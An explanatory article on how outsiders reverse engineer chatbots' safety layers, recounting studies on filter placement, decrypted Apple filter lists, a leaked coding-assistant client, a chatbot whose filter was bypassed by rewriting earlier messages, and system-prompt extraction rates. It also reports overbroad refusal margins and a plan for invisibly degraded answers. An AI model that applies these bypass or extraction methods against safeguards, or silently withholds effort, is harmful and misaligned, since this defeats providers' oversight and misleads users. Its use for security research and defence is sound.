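# Reverse engineering chatbot software to find weaknesses in its safety measures

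## How a deployed chatbot is built and where its safety measures sit

A chatbot is a service in which a language model answers messages from users. The model is a program that reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, one after another. Providers set rules against producing certain content, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and build safety measures to enforce those rules. A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to produce content that these measures are meant to prevent.

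People who want a jailbreak often begin by studying how the service fits together, and so do the researchers whom providers ask to find weaknesses first. This is a kind of reverse engineering, which means reconstructing a system's design from the finished product or its behaviour. How much they can reconstruct depends mostly on whose computer each part runs on. The client, such as an app or a web page, runs on the user's device. The server runs on the provider's computers, which a user can send requests to but cannot inspect or change.

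### One message, from the device to the server and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, the app (the client) combines the text with proof that the user has logged in, and perhaps the earlier conversation, and sends it all over the network. Everything up to that point happens on hardware the user controls. *Mobile Top 10 2016-M9-Reverse Engineering*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, says that an attacker usually starts by downloading the app from an app store and taking it apart in a private environment. OWASP's *Technical Risks of Reverse Engineering and Unauthorized Code Modification* notes that the attacker can also modify much of the code directly. A client that blocked messages containing forbidden words would therefore stop only users who hadn't modified it. A few companies, including Apple, also run a small model on the device, so the model's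 files are on hardware the user controls too.

The server first runs ordinary checks that have little to do with language: whether the account is in good standing, whether it has used up its allowance, and whether the request has the right form. The user can change the request but not the program that checks it, and learns about that program only through error messages. Many chatbots come from companies that rent a model from a larger provider. Messages to these chatbots usually pass through the company's server and then the provider's, and the user can't inspect either.

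Next, the server puts the system prompt, a normally hidden set of instructions from the provider or app maker, in front of the user's text. The instructions cover such things as the chatbot's name, its tone and the topics it should avoid. Users cannot access the stored copy, but the model receives the instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so it can repeat the instructions in an answer. If an app maker assembles the system prompt in the client instead, the user can read and rewrite it.

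The message may then go through an input filter. A filter is a program separate from the chat model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Papers often call this a "guardrail", but the meaning of that term varies. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) counts the model's own safety training as a guardrail, alongside external models and fixed rules. Using one word for all of these hides the fact that safety training changes the model itself, while a provider can replace a filter without changing the model. This difference matters to anyone investigating a refusal.

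If the filter lets the message through, the model generates a response, which may be a refusal. Providers train their models to decline certain requests, and a model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model of that September, describes this training as "one layer of defense". OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters, so that a weakness in one would be less likely to recur in the other. It also ran the card's main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production filters, so those scores apply only to the model and not to the whole service.

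An output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and the client displays whatever gets through.

Account monitoring works more slowly and over many messages. A check on one message at a time may miss a harmful project that a user has split, across several sessions, into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. App makers who use its models can attach an identifier for each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Baidu's chatbot Ernie was already suspending accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks when Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the timing study of chatbot defences in *MASTERKEY*.

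Monitoring also affects the other layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same chatbot and receive different answers. An investigator whose probing has raised the account's risk rating may be testing a stricter service than lower-risk accounts get.

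### Kinds of filter

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks and sorts them by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing filters examine the user's message before the model receives it. Intra-processing filters work while the model runs and use the numbers it computes internally. Post-processing filters examine the text the model produces.

The survey also sorts filters by method. The simplest use rules, such as blocklists and hash-matching, both of which OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists among the company's safeguards. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss whatever their writers did not anticipate. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score each text, and the provider chooses the score at which it blocks. The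 most expensive filters are themselves language models, which can check a whole conversation against a written policy.

Large services combine these measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its system. The previous version checked the user's message with one classifier and the model's answer with another, and testers got past it with coded answers that looked harmless when read without the question. The replacement, an exchange classifier, scores each new batch of tokens together with the preceding conversation. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

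The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final design that check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the chat model has already produced. At each token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the model's internal activity at that point, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. A high score does not block anything. It sends the exchange to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, so the first stage can afford plenty of false alarms. In a trial on live traffic, in which it had no power to block, the finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The published figure for the previous generation was 0.38%. It also needed less than a fortieth of the computation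 of the exchange classifier alone.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra. A fast classifier checks every conversation, but only for whether the subject is sensitive. Conversations it flags are passed to a slower reasoning model that can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity can also pause the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether to stop it.

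Some safety systems can send a request to a different model instead of passing or blocking it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to the less capable Opus 5, and the user sees the switch. The classifier deliberately catches a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. That margin was wide when the model came out in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. An August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Because of such margins, an outsider who collects blocked requests learns where the provider has set a cautious boundary, but not which requests the provider considers dangerous.

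A safety measure can also leave no visible sign. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Fable 5's original system card, which said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Understanding AI reported that Anthropic switched to a visible downgrade after a day of angry reaction. Anthropic also rewrote the card to match. Under the original plan, an outsider studying these safeguards would have seen somewhat worse answers than Claude could have given, instead of refusals.

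### Which layer refused

A sketch with one model and one filter captures most of this. Let $x$ be the user's message and $s$ the system prompt. The model $f$ produces a draft answer, and the filter $g$ turns the draft into what the user receives:

$$y = f(s, x), \qquad z = g(x, y).$$

The filter can pass the draft, so that $z = y$, change it, or block it and substitute a stock refusal. An input filter is the special case in which $g$ decides from $x$ alone, and if it blocks, $f$ never runs. A jailbreak succeeds only if $f$ writes the harmful text and $g$ lets it through.

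The user sees only $z$. If $z$ reads "I can't help with that", either the model wrote the sentence and the filter passed it, or the filter put it there. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), by the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, stresses that refusals from the model and the filter can look almost identical even though the two defences have different weaknesses. A filter fails when it misclassifies a text or never receives it, while a trained refusal fails when some wording or context leads the model away from the behaviour it learned. An attacker who cannot tell which defence produced a refusal may aim many attempts at the wrong one, and a defender who cannot tell may believe a filter is working when it is blocking nothing.

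Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how large that second mistake can be. They ran both parts themselves, so they knew the exact sentence the filter substituted when it blocked. Since a block means that the model never answers, every refusal had one source, and the filter's share was simple to compute:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{filter blocks}}{\text{filter blocks} + \text{model refusals}}.$$

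Experimenters put a text filter called WildGuard in front of two openly available models and sent 100 harmful requests in each of three conditions. The filter blocked none of the requests sent as images, which it does not read. When the requests were sent as disguised text, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. The experimenters then let the filter read the undisguised version of each request, which no deployed filter could do. It blocked 98 and accounted for 99% of the requests stopped. The defence and the models were the same throughout, and all three conditions would have had the same description in an ordinary results table.

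The gap also appeared between filters. When the requests were in images, one model behind a filter that reads images gave 100 refusals out of 100, 99 of which came from the filter. The same model behind a text-only filter gave 91, none of which came from the filter. Zhang and colleagues measured which component refused, not how much harm the refusals prevented, so these results do not show that the second system is unsafe. They do show that its safety depended entirely on the model and could disappear if the operator switched to a more compliant one.

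An operator can make this count from its own records because it knows what its filter outputs, but an outsider has to infer it. OpenAI gave outside testing firms feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, and reported that this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have.

### Reading the program, watching it run, testing it from outside

To study the client, investigators can use established software security methods. Y-Security's *Mobile App Tampering and Reverse Engineering* distinguishes reverse engineering, which aims to understand an app's code, from tampering, which aims to change the app. Reverse engineering uses static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis means reading the program without running it. The investigator converts the compiled file into something closer to source code and searches the text and settings stored inside.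 This can reveal code that the app never uses, so a feature found in the files may not exist in the live service. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching its memory, files and network traffic. It shows what the program did, but only for the actions the investigator triggered.

Both used to take a lot of expert labour, but AI has changed that. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, which requires a model to reverse engineer 262 compiled program files, some with software protection, without source code. With four attempts at each file, Astra fully solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

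Static and dynamic analysis need a copy of the program, so neither can be used on software that stays on the server. Investigators must instead use black-box testing, in which they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code or the model's weights. They guess a design, predict how it would respond to a new input, and check the prediction. Some of the evidence comes from side channels, which leak information through something other than the answer's content, such as the response time. Several designs can produce the same responses, so the conclusions are probable, not certain. They also hold only for the product tested and the date of the test. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for unauthorised actions covers one of the company's programming interfaces but not another.

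| Layer | Where it runs | What the user can read | What the user can change | What an outsider must infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | User's device | Program files, stored text, network traffic | Anything in their own copy | Whether the server relies on the client's checks |
| Request checks | Server | Error messages | The contents of the request | The limits and rules behind the errors |
| System prompt | Server, unless the app maker assembles it in the client | Whatever the model repeats | Nothing in the server's copy | The exact wording |
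| Input filter | Server | At most a notice of a block | Their own message | Whether it exists, its topics, method and threshold |
| Model with trained refusals | Server, occasionally the device | Its answers | Their own message | Which requests it has learned to refuse |
| Checks during generation and output filter | Server | Text that gets through, pauses, notices of a switch | Their own message | Whether the filter or the model refused |
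| Account monitoring | Server | Warnings and restrictions | Their own conduct | The signals and thresholds in use |

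## What can be read from the software on the user's device

How much an investigator can read in a chatbot's client depends on the kind of client. A web page's code is sent to the browser, whose developer tools show both the code and the messages exchanged with the server. A phone app is compiled, so its code is harder to read, but the text and settings packaged with it often open in an ordinary text editor. Some desktop programs are also compiled, while others are web pages packaged as programs. If the model runs on the device, the maker must also deliver its weights and any prompts and filters needed there.

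Investigators look for six kinds of material:

| Material | What it suggests about the safety design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template (fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text) | The model's task, and the mistakes the maker worried about | Whether the live product uses this version, and how well the model follows it |
| Word list | The exact terms that a rule-based filter catches | Why a term is there, and what other layers catch |
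| Category names | How the maker divides up forbidden content | Where the line runs within a category |
| Feature switch (a setting that turns code on or off) | Features and safeguards that the maker has built or is testing | Whether the switch is on, and for whom |
| Server address | Which companies and services receive data | What they do with it |
| Local check | The rule itself, including any threshold | Whether the server repeats the check |

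Released software often contains unused files, so an investigator has to check whether the live product uses each item found, either by watching the program run or by testing a prediction based on the item.

### Apple's prompt files of 2024

Apple Intelligence is a set of features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers that summarise notifications, rewrite text, suggest email replies and make images. Some of them use a language model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), explains that the company did not design this model as a chatbot for general knowledge. The model still needs instructions and filters, as a chatbot does, and for requests that never leave the device, these must also be on the device.

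In August 2024 a Reddit user called devanxd2000 looked through the system files of a test version of macOS and found prompts in plain English. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced two of them. One was a template for email replies, with instructions to stay within 50 words and not make up facts. The other appeared to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. It contained instructions for a language model to label each request "Safe" or "Unsafe" and to list the categories that any unsafe request violated. The twelve categories were child sexual exploitation and abuse imagery, drugs, gore, harassment, hate, nudity or sexual content, offensive words, self-harm, terrorism or extremism, toxic content, violence, and weapons.

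That prompt shows that the filter checks the request before any image is generated, and that it relies on a language model following instructions instead of on a word list. Such a filter fails when the model misreads the request or follows instructions hidden inside it. Willison predicted from reading the prompt, not from testing the filter, that people would find it easy to trick. The category names are less useful because the prompt doesn't define their scope. "Weapons", for example, might cover a museum cannon or only a working gun.

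Willison also misread the files at first. He took them as evidence that Apple was using plain prompts for tasks such as summarising, rather than adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one job. He then added a correction, because a developer can train an adapter to work with a particular prompt, so Apple might be using both. Apple's 2025 report describes its features as running through adapters on top of a base model. Anyone who tried the prompts on another model would have been testing something different from Apple's product.

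Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* raised the more basic doubt that the files might be left over from development and play no part in what users see. It quotes a reporter from The Verge who noticed that the files refer to the model as "ajax", the rumoured internal name of Apple's language model. That detail makes the files more likely to be genuine, but it does not show whether the software used them. The discovery revealed part of a safety design but did not change how any check worked.

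### The decrypted rule files of 2025

By 2025 Apple was encrypting the rule files for its on-device safety filters. In the middle of that year, a researcher using the name BlueFalconHD got the key from the running software and published decrypted versions. Encryption protects such files only in storage. To compare text with a list of forbidden phrases, the device must decrypt the list, which puts both the key and the readable list in the memory of a machine that belongs to the user. Encryption still makes extraction harder, and it would have stopped the kind of browsing that turned up the 2024 prompts.

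The files were organised by feature. One folder was called "com.apple.gm.safety_deny.output.summarization.cu_summary.proactive.generic". Most of the name is easy to interpret as referring to a safety rule that denies something in the output when the system writes a summary without being asked. Other folders covered summaries that a user requests, suggested email replies and programming help, and there were versions for different countries. The folder names alone therefore showed in some detail which features had a rule-based filter and at which stage it acted.

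The list contained phrases and patterns, typically like `(?i)\bLiz\s+Truss\b`. Here `(?i)` makes the match ignore capital letters, each `\b` requires the edge of a word, and `\s+` accepts any amount of space between the two names. Other patterns covered politicians from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and elsewhere. One misspelled the surname of Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, so it could not match the correct spelling. An outsider sending test messages might have taken a long time to find that error, or might have mistaken it for a policy. Some rules were unrelated to safety and corrected the capitalisation of Apple's product names.

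One list contained many expressions for death and killing. Its folder name suggested that it might apply only to summaries the user hadn't requested, such as those of incoming notifications. If so, it would stop the software from summarizing the news of someone's death in one line, and the user would presumably see the original message instead. Some early readers had concluded that Apple wanted to keep its AI away from the whole subject.

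A reader of the files tested this interpretation. The folder for Writing Tools, which summarise text at the user's request, listed only two phrases to reject: the name of an old racial caricature and "granular mango serpent", probably a nonsense phrase that lets engineers check the filter without typing anything offensive. As the reader had predicted, Writing Tools summarised passages that mentioned death. They returned an error when the summary should have contained either of the two phrases. The test is much better evidence than the file alone because it shows that the rule was active and that the death list did not apply to this feature. The reader could not tell, however, whether the input filter or the output filter caused the error.

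Other inferences went beyond what the files showed. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one participant noticed that the American list for email replies blocked phrases such as "illegal immigrant", and that the Danish list blocked the same phrases in Danish. A list written for Denmark would probably have included different terms. The participant concluded that Apple's only aim was to avoid bad press in America. The translated phrases suggest that Apple had not written the Danish list from scratch, but it might have translated the American one simply to save work. Another participant at first wondered whether the files belonged to a system for reporting illegal material on people's devices, which they did not.

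The filters kept running unchanged after the word list was published, but publication partly weakened them, because anyone with the list knows that wording it doesn't match will get past that layer. Readers soon noticed that the list lacked a common euphemism for death, and that several of its patterns would catch harmless uses of words like "execute" and "pass". Learning only the category names of a trained classifier reveals less, because its decisions depend on weights that the names don't describe.

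The lists were also only one layer of the safety measures. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a respondent apologises for false alarms and points developers to a documented setting that turns off the on-device filters for jobs such as summarising news articles, but warns that the model may still refuse in some cases. The decrypted files contained nothing about those trained refusals. SecurityWeek describes an attack on the local model in which researchers from RSAC had to combine two methods.

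### Models that anyone can run

When a filter is itself a trained model on the device, an investigator can run it as often as they like. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, mostly by downloading system images Apple distributes publicly. These were small models for single tasks, such as sorting text messages or recognising hand gestures, not chatbots. The learned values in 368 of the files were unencrypted. The researchers converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary software could load, and ran more than 82,000 tests across the collection. No provider could have limited the number of tests or noticed a suspicious pattern in them, as it could with a filter on a server. Results from one device also apply to another, since all 22 files in one format from the iPad's system were identical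 to their iPhone counterparts.

For the American version of the text-message filter, the researchers had the model but not the component that converts a message into the model's inputs, so they used a substitute. With this setup, slightly altering the messages changed the model's label in 14 of 20 cases, but the figure might be different on a real phone. They also measured only the model's labels, not whether a message ended up in the inbox or the junk folder.

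In another experiment, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one model's weight file and reversed its prediction for 7 of 8 test inputs. They did this on a virtual iPhone whose protections they had already disabled. An owner who does the same changes only their own copy. That is harmless if the model predicts which contact they will write to next, but if the maker relies on the model to limit what the owner can do, the edit removes that limit.

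The team reported three findings to Apple: a crash, internal build labels left in the files, and internal storage paths. Apple declined all three, saying they did not cross a security boundary, and the researchers agreed about the crash. Apple's position is reasonable for the labels and paths too, because someone who reads files on their own device has not broken into anything. But it also means that a maker designing a safety measure cannot treat the contents of such files as secret.

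### Source code released by mistake

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. Its client runs on a developer's computer, sends requests to the Claude model on a server, and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing files. Companies that keep their source code private usually scramble it before release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the researcher Chaofan Shou found on 31 March that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file engineers use to trace errors in the scrambled code back to the original. The file exposed about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then, according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had copied the code more than 40,000 times.

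Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) reports that the files contained system prompts and switches for unreleased features. Two of these, Kairos and autoDream, drew particular attention. Their code is good evidence that Anthropic had worked on them, but only weak evidence of what it would release or when.

Anthropic called the leak a packaging error and said that it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The leak also gave no one control over Claude's trained refusals or the filters on Anthropic's servers, since neither is in the client. The client does contain checks on the assistant's actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding assistants, describes Claude Code's permission system as having three layers. When the assistant delegates work to a background copy of itself, only the first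 two layers are available, so an action that would normally require the user's approval is refused. The program also counts refusals during a session and goes back to asking the user after a set number.

These checks protect the user from the assistant, so it makes sense to run them on the user's computer. A developer who disables them puts their own files at risk and gains no new power over the model. The leaked code could be more useful to a third party who hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the assistant will obey them. The leak did not disable the checks, but the code would help that person work out which actions need approval.

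### Enforcement left to the client

If the client enforces a restriction on the user, the user can inspect how it works. TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, did most of its keyword filtering in the client, for example, and researchers studied it there in 2011. Today's chatbots make most decisions about what to block on the server, but some still leave part of the enforcement to the web page.

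Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, when someone asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square, it began typing an answer, then deleted it and displayed a stock apology. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) investigated how such censorship works. They tested DeepSeek and four other Chinese services, Baidu-Chat, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese. They asked each question five times and recorded the decrypted traffic between their browser and the server. The services' filters enforce state censorship rather than rules about, say, weapons, but the engineering problem is the same.

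When an output filter blocked an answer, all five services had already sent some or all of it to the browser. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average almost as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the entire answer, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes only a word or two. When a service blocked an answer after searching the web, the browser had already received the search results too. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question.

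This weakened the safety measure itself. The filters on the servers classified the answers as intended, but too late to keep the text from the user, and the last step depended on a page that the user controls. A provider can avoid the problem by holding text back until a filter has checked it, but answers then take longer to appear.

The traffic also showed which layer had produced a refusal. Qwen's error messages showed whether the block came at the input or the output stage, while DeepSeek and Kimi gave a content filter as the reason for stopping. On screen, a DeepSeek input block looked like an ordinary refusal by the model and could be identified only from the traffic.

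Other labels were harder to interpret. Doubao attached a risk code between 0 and 13 to its messages, and Ablove and colleagues found that every blocked exchange carried 1, 5, 6 or 13. These codes were associated with blocking, but the researchers could not determine what each one meant to ByteDance, Doubao's developer. The measurements date from March 2025, and the services were already changing quickly.

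Server addresses also supported only limited conclusions. DeepSeek and Kimi both sent usage data to addresses associated with a ByteDance subsidiary, which indicates that they share an analytics supplier but does not show that they share a filter. In *AppleStorm*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid (2025) examined Apple Intelligence's traffic for privacy risks and advised users to block one of Apple's addresses, because doing so did not hinder functionality. An address in the traffic may therefore belong to a service that the feature does not need.

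Age checks on adult websites provide a parallel outside AI. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 41 video streaming sites that used age verification in at least one of four European countries. Eight required an account, and 17 either sent no content before the check or sent only images that the server had already blurred. Most of the others sent clear video and relied on the browser to blur it. On eight sites, the researchers removed the blur with a trivial change to the page. Some sites had added code that detects such changes and restores the blur. This code takes more effort to defeat, but it still runs in the visitor's browser.

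A server can also run a check itself and still rely on information the client supplies. In December 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners described flaws in the train operator Eurostar's customer-service chatbot. The client sent the whole conversation with each new message, but the server verified only the latest message, so a user could rewrite earlier ones and the model would receive them unchecked. In CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the tester describes using this flaw to get past the filter and obtain the model's name and system prompt. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the flaws have since been fixed.

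How much that failure mattered is disputed. The blogger mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. The chatbot was a public help service with no demonstrated access to other customers' data and no ability to change bookings, so someone who got past the filter could only change the text it showed them. That is a fair description of the harm shown, although it depends on what the chatbot was connected to at the time. The same flaw would have been serious in a chatbot that could issue refunds if the filter was the only safeguard.

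## Recovering a chatbot's hidden instructions

A chatbot's answers can reveal its system prompt even when the prompt stays on the server, where taking apart the client software can't expose it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency* describes uncovering such prompts as "a hobby of sorts" for jailbreakers.

The leak is possible because the model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, with labels marking the source of each part. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, explain that these labels are a convention and do not separate the two parts inside the model. The model computes each new token from everything before it, so it can copy, translate or summarise the system prompt just as it can the user's own text. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt when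 the two conflict, but this learned tendency can fail when a request differs from those in training. No code between the model and its system prompt checks who is asking, as code normally does before a database returns a record.

### How often extraction works

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, placed prompts they already knew behind 11 models and tried to recover each one with up to 105 short requests. They counted a prompt $p$ as recovered if their best guess $g$ satisfied

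$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \ge 0.9,$$

where LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts. In other words, the guess had to contain at least 90% of the prompt. Average success ranged from 68% to 95% depending on the model, and was 86% for GPT-4, at a cost of less than a dollar per prompt.

Those prompts were short, but a commercial prompt today may contain thousands of tokens of tool descriptions, procedures and safety rules. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an older extraction method on prompts from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens long. Recovery got worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and when the user could see the final answer but not the model's intermediate steps.

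Serpa and colleagues carried out the broadest test, on 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. The other 67 did not necessarily resist the attack, since 50 were still pending at the end and the researchers discarded 17. Counting four models added later, 170 of the 300 successes involved switching to a language other than English, usually French.

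A model cannot guess a random 16-character code, so each success is certain to be a real leak. But the study required only one success per model and does not estimate how often a model would leak. It also does not show that the same models would produce harmful content, which depends on different training.

### Real prompt or plausible invention

Outside investigators have no planted code to look for in a commercial chatbot's prompt. Language models can write convincing system prompts on request, so a recovered text may be invented. Investigators usually check by asking again in different ways, in separate conversations. The answers should match if the model is copying its prompt and vary if it is inventing one. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a small model to judge from this kind of agreement whether an extraction was genuine. For most of the chat models they examined, its high-confidence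 judgments were correct more than 90% of the time.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 commercial models. For most of them, they used agreement between answers as evidence that they had recovered the hidden instructions. Their program could choose from 28 conversational tactics and make 20 attempts per model, and it learned which tactics worked on each. It then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, and counted an average of 0.7 as success. All 41 models reached that score, 33 of them after a single request.

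That 100% is weaker evidence than the 82% from the planted codes. By the researchers' classification, only one model gave its prompt word for word, 29% gave a detailed paraphrase, and 68% gave little more than a name and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Zheng and colleagues also reached the models through OpenRouter instead of the companies' own apps. Anthropic, for example, does not apply its app's prompt to requests made through its programming interface. Some of the models may therefore have had no provider's prompt to reveal, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless may describe itself that way every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the program asked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether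 they are accurate.

Comparing the recovered text with a known original is a better test, and two such comparisons show that the method can recover real content. Text recovered from xAI's Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt xAI had published. Text recovered from one of Claude Code's helper agents scored 0.94 against text that others had taken from the program's files.

A recovered instruction can score as very similar to the original and still contain a serious error. Li and colleagues describe an instruction to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that said the agent must refuse to do all of this scored 97 out of 100 on a common measure of similarity, while a correct version in a different format scored 87. Someone studying safety rules needs to know whether a rule permits or forbids something, and such a score may not show it.

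The published version of a prompt may be out of date. In March 2024, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted Claude 3's prompt in several languages. The extracted versions agreed with one another, but they lacked three sentences from the version made public that month and contained one extra sentence. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

Publishing a chatbot's prompt can make later extractions harder to verify. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of the chatbot, refused to show its prompt. Willison at first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then added that the page might be failing to display text that contained formatting tags. Another user obtained a prompt, but Grok 4 Heavy can search the web, so it might have found and repeated the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

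### What a recovered prompt is worth

A prompt's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it contains. A prompt that sets only a name and a tone is of little use, except to a competitor who wants to copy the product. Tool descriptions are more useful because they show what the chatbot can do besides talk. The prompts from Claude Code, for example, showed which helper agent could only read files and which could run commands.

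Some hidden prompts contain facts about the user. In 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, account name and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could therefore target particular people by planting instructions in text Grok might read. Passwords and access keys are the most dangerous things a prompt can contain, because anyone who obtains one can use it without the chatbot.

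It is harder to judge how much an attacker gains by learning the safety rules in a prompt. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who learns of an exception, such as fuller answers in an educational context, can write a request to fit it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Reading the prompt also does not disable trained refusals or separate filters. Attackers may not need the exact text. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* points out that they can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

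No published experiment appears to measure whether knowing a system prompt makes jailbreaks for harmful content more successful. Li and colleagues came closest with a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions replace an application's. They tried to make a chatbot abandon its task and print a harmless fixed phrase. This worked 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 40.7% to 76.7% of the time with one, depending on which of six extraction methods had supplied the text.

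Knowledge of the prompt probably explains only part of that gain. The attempt without the prompt was a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, while the attempts with it used a milder request built around the recovered text. The texts recovered by the method behind the 40.7% figure contained, on average, only 0.3% of the original prompts' key terms. The success rate still tripled, which suggests that the new wording accounted for much of the gain. The best extraction method recovered 31% of the key terms and also produced the highest injection rate, so accurate knowledge may also help. An experiment that kept the wording the same and compared the real prompt with an invented one would show how much that knowledge contributes.

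*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a much smaller effect from knowing only the names of the model and its user. When the attacker's hidden message used both names correctly, the attack's success rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. Guessing either name wrong lowered it from 12.7% to 11.1%.

### Publish it or keep it private

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's own software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only what the limit is. If the bank relies on the model to enforce it, a customer may be able to get the model to ignore it, even without having seen the prompt.

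Some providers publish their prompts. Anthropic began doing so regularly in August 2024, and Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, welcomed the texts as documentation that providers had never thought to write. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is turned on.

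xAI started in May 2025, after someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process. An xAI engineer had already argued, after an earlier unapproved change, that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. But in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed instructions that its public collection did not contain. Willison noted that the company updated the collection by hand and urged it to automate the process. Extraction therefore remains useful even when a provider publishes, because it gives outsiders a way to check whether the published text is the one in use.

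Most large providers kept their system prompts private in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* compared seven of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing for their leading systems, and Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI disclosed nothing for the services they host themselves.

Researchers give a commercial reason and a security reason for keeping prompts secret. Many products are a rented model plus a carefully written prompt, so anyone with the prompt can rent the same model and offer much the same service. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito call the way such a product uses its model its "secret sauce". On security, Zheng and colleagues argue that a prompt can help an attacker plan. Even imperfect secrecy has some commercial value because it makes copying harder. The security reason is weaker, because a determined attacker can probably obtain much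 of the prompt anyway, and researchers have largely not measured how much having it helps.

### Defences and their limits

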